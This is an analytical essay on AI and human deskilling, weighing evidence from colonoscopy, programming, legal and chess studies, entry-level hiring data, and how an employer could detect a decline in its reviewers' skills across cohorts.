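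There is little direct evidence of people learning wrong skills from AI. The closest evidence Yao cites is a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. Participants lost some of their knowledge that the AI lacked, which is the knowledge a reviewer most needs.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marked suspicious growths on the screen. The centres switched the system on or off according to the date. The researchers compared the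 three months before its introduction with the three months after.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

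The study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload may be responsible. The patients were also slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but patients from the waiting lists may have differed in unrecorded ways. Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, since the two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops.

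The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. If the doctors had only come to depend on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before it arrived. Instead, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 25.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. Something that affected every examination, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may therefore have changed too. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, so any decline seems to have been in less dangerous growths.

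Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially when the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. If so, they kept their knowledge and might recover quickly, but nobody followed them for long enough to find out. Sánchez concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Budzyń study also can't show what happens to doctors who train with AI, because all of its doctors had trained without it.

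### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment from Anthropic's research fellowship, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

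The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also describes the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not clearly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most for checking AI. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors. The typical participant without AI encountered three and had to resolve them, while the typical participant with AI encountered one.

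How people used the AI seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns:

| Way of using AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
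| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. Telling the others to do the same might not raise their scores as much.

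The experiment lasted about an hour and tested participants immediately after the task. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or less, so the experiment shows how working programmers pick up a new tool, not how beginners learn to program. Participants had to work as fast as they could, and none had a job that depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can use them with less thought. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

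AI may also change what juniors learn from colleagues. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 junior developers said they no longer asked senior staff how to write code, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and system design. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI, though some guarded against this with rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand. A senior developer who no longer hears the basic questions may not realise which basics a junior has missed.

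### When AI improves learning

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), participants who practised writing with AI improved more on a test a day later than those who practised without it, despite making less effort. They also improved more than people who received feedback from human editors. In a further experiment, people who only read a cover letter written by AI did as well as people who practised with the tool, so AI may teach by giving good examples whose structure learners can copy. It is less clear that such examples teach people to spot a bad letter.

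A study of law students also surprised its researchers, who had expected students who used AI to summarise legal materials to understand the principles less well afterwards. Those students instead did better than the others on a later task that everyone completed without AI, according to the abstract reposted by the blog Centennial Man (2026). But when everyone used AI to revise a memo, the weak memos improved and the strong ones got worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

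The design of the AI can determine whether people learn. Yao describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised pupils' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% in exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss in exam grades. Chess players improved by training against computers, which replaced their opponents, but the players still had to find their own moves.

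The most relevant experiment for professional training followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months, and is summarised in The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. On a final task without AI, lawyers who had been given it earlier scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, so on average they had not lost skill. But the benefit went mainly to senior lawyers. Juniors did not improve on average, and more of them scored either well or poorly. The researchers interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

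If juniors who could review a draft alone and juniors who couldn't both produce good drafts with AI, their employer can't tell them apart from their daily work. An average across the two groups would also hide the difference.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Accounting software took over the arithmetic and gave accountants more time for tax strategy. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because anyone can look up forgotten syntax. A loan officer who can't work out compound interest by hand is no worse at judging borrowers.

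The comparison with calculators works where a tool almost never fails, or where people can detect its failures by other means. People don't check a calculator by long division. But a bank employs a reviewer because its program makes mistakes, so she can't safely lose the skill she needs to find them. Yao makes the related point that losing routine skills looks harmless while AI is available and reliable, but not where it is weak or absent.

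Checking may require only some of the skills needed to do the whole job. An officer can compare the income on a payslip with the income in the file even if she could never have drafted the offer. Before a bank stops teaching juniors to draft offers, it could test whether those who never learned catch fewer errors than those who did. If they catch as many, ending the training would not weaken oversight.

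People may also gain new skills. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do. About 37% described work they couldn't do before, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. These are self-reports, and being able to produce more with AI doesn't mean being able to judge the result.

### Fewer beginners

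The supply of reviewers depends on how many people enter a profession as well as on what they learn there. A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, found that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

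AI is only a possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The evidence on beginners is more specific, but the change is smaller. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. An 8% drop from a 20% share, for example, would leave 18.4%.

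Employers report the opposite trend. In a Strada Institute survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters, 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13% said they reduced it (Kentucky Chamber, *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026). But the survey counts employers, not jobs, so total entry-level hiring could still have fallen if, for example, one bank hired 500 fewer juniors while twenty firms each hired 20 more.

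No study has tracked whether a cut in junior hiring leads to a shortage of reviewers, so the effect can only be inferred. Suppose a bank hires 100 junior officers a year, 8% of those remaining leave each year, and an officer needs ten years to become a good reviewer. Each year's intake then produces about 43 reviewers. If the bank hires only 70 juniors a year from 2027, the number of new reviewers will fall to about 30 a year from 2037.

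The bank would be slow to notice. If its reviewers all stayed for another 20 years, those from earlier intakes would still make up most of the total, and the number of reviewers would be only 1.5% lower in 2037 and 15% lower in 2046. Hiring more juniors at that point would take another ten years to fix the problem. The bank could recruit reviewers from other banks instead, unless those banks had made the same cuts.

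This example uses a much larger cut than the job postings suggest. With 8% fewer juniors, an intake would yield 40 reviewers instead of 43. What they learn could matter more. If reviewers who trained with AI caught 45% of errors instead of 60%, each intake would catch 25% fewer errors, compared with 8% fewer from the cut in hiring.

The ten years are also an assumption. The experiments with radiologists don't rule out that most of the protection against wrong advice develops in the first few years. If it does, a shortage would appear sooner but take less time to repair. A bank whose program improves may also need fewer reviewers, because reviewing every decision of an accurate program can do more harm than good.

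### What would reveal a cohort effect?

Yao comes closest to comparing generations of learners. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Some users had reached the finals of international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

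People who took up competitive programming later practised in ways that looked more like AI use, but the change did not clearly coincide with the release of AI tools. Among users who had not reached the supervised contests, those with a stronger AI pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points (6% of the average gain). There was no clear link between the pattern and rating gains among users who had reached them. Among finalists in the university contest who started in the AI era, those whose practice shifted more towards the pattern tended to score higher (p = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI do their practice for them.

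These results can't show whether one generation is less skilled than the last. Codeforces ratings measure people against each other, so they could stay the same if every newcomer became worse by the same amount. Scores in the supervised contests count problems solved, but the problems change every year and only successful contestants take part.

A better test would give each year's recruits the same task, without AI, at the same stage of their careers. The bank could ask officers two years into the job to review a mix of correct files and files with planted errors. Suppose they catch 60% of the errors in 2026 and 45% in 2031. Both groups have the same experience, but the test year has changed along with the intake, so the fall could still be a period effect. The bank should also test officers with 15 years' experience in both years. If their results fall by as much, something has probably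 affected everyone, but if their results stay the same, the problem lies with the newer recruits.

Even that would not prove a lasting difference. The bank would need to test the 2031 group again several years later, because its members might have learned more slowly but caught up by then. The longest of the learning experiments described here lasted three months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while usage records cover many people but don't show what they have learned.

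The bank would have to supervise the test. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after clearer instructions. The bank would also need to test applicants when it hires them, because if it halved its intake and kept only the strongest applicants, scores might rise even if its training had got worse.

Beginners who learned their job without AI are the best comparison group, and they are already disappearing. Officers hired in 2020 learned the job before ChatGPT, but by the end of 2026 they will have six years' experience, so nobody can test them as beginners. Old records could help, such as results from supervised licensing exams that reuse some questions, or trainee doctors' detection rates from before their hospitals introduced AI.
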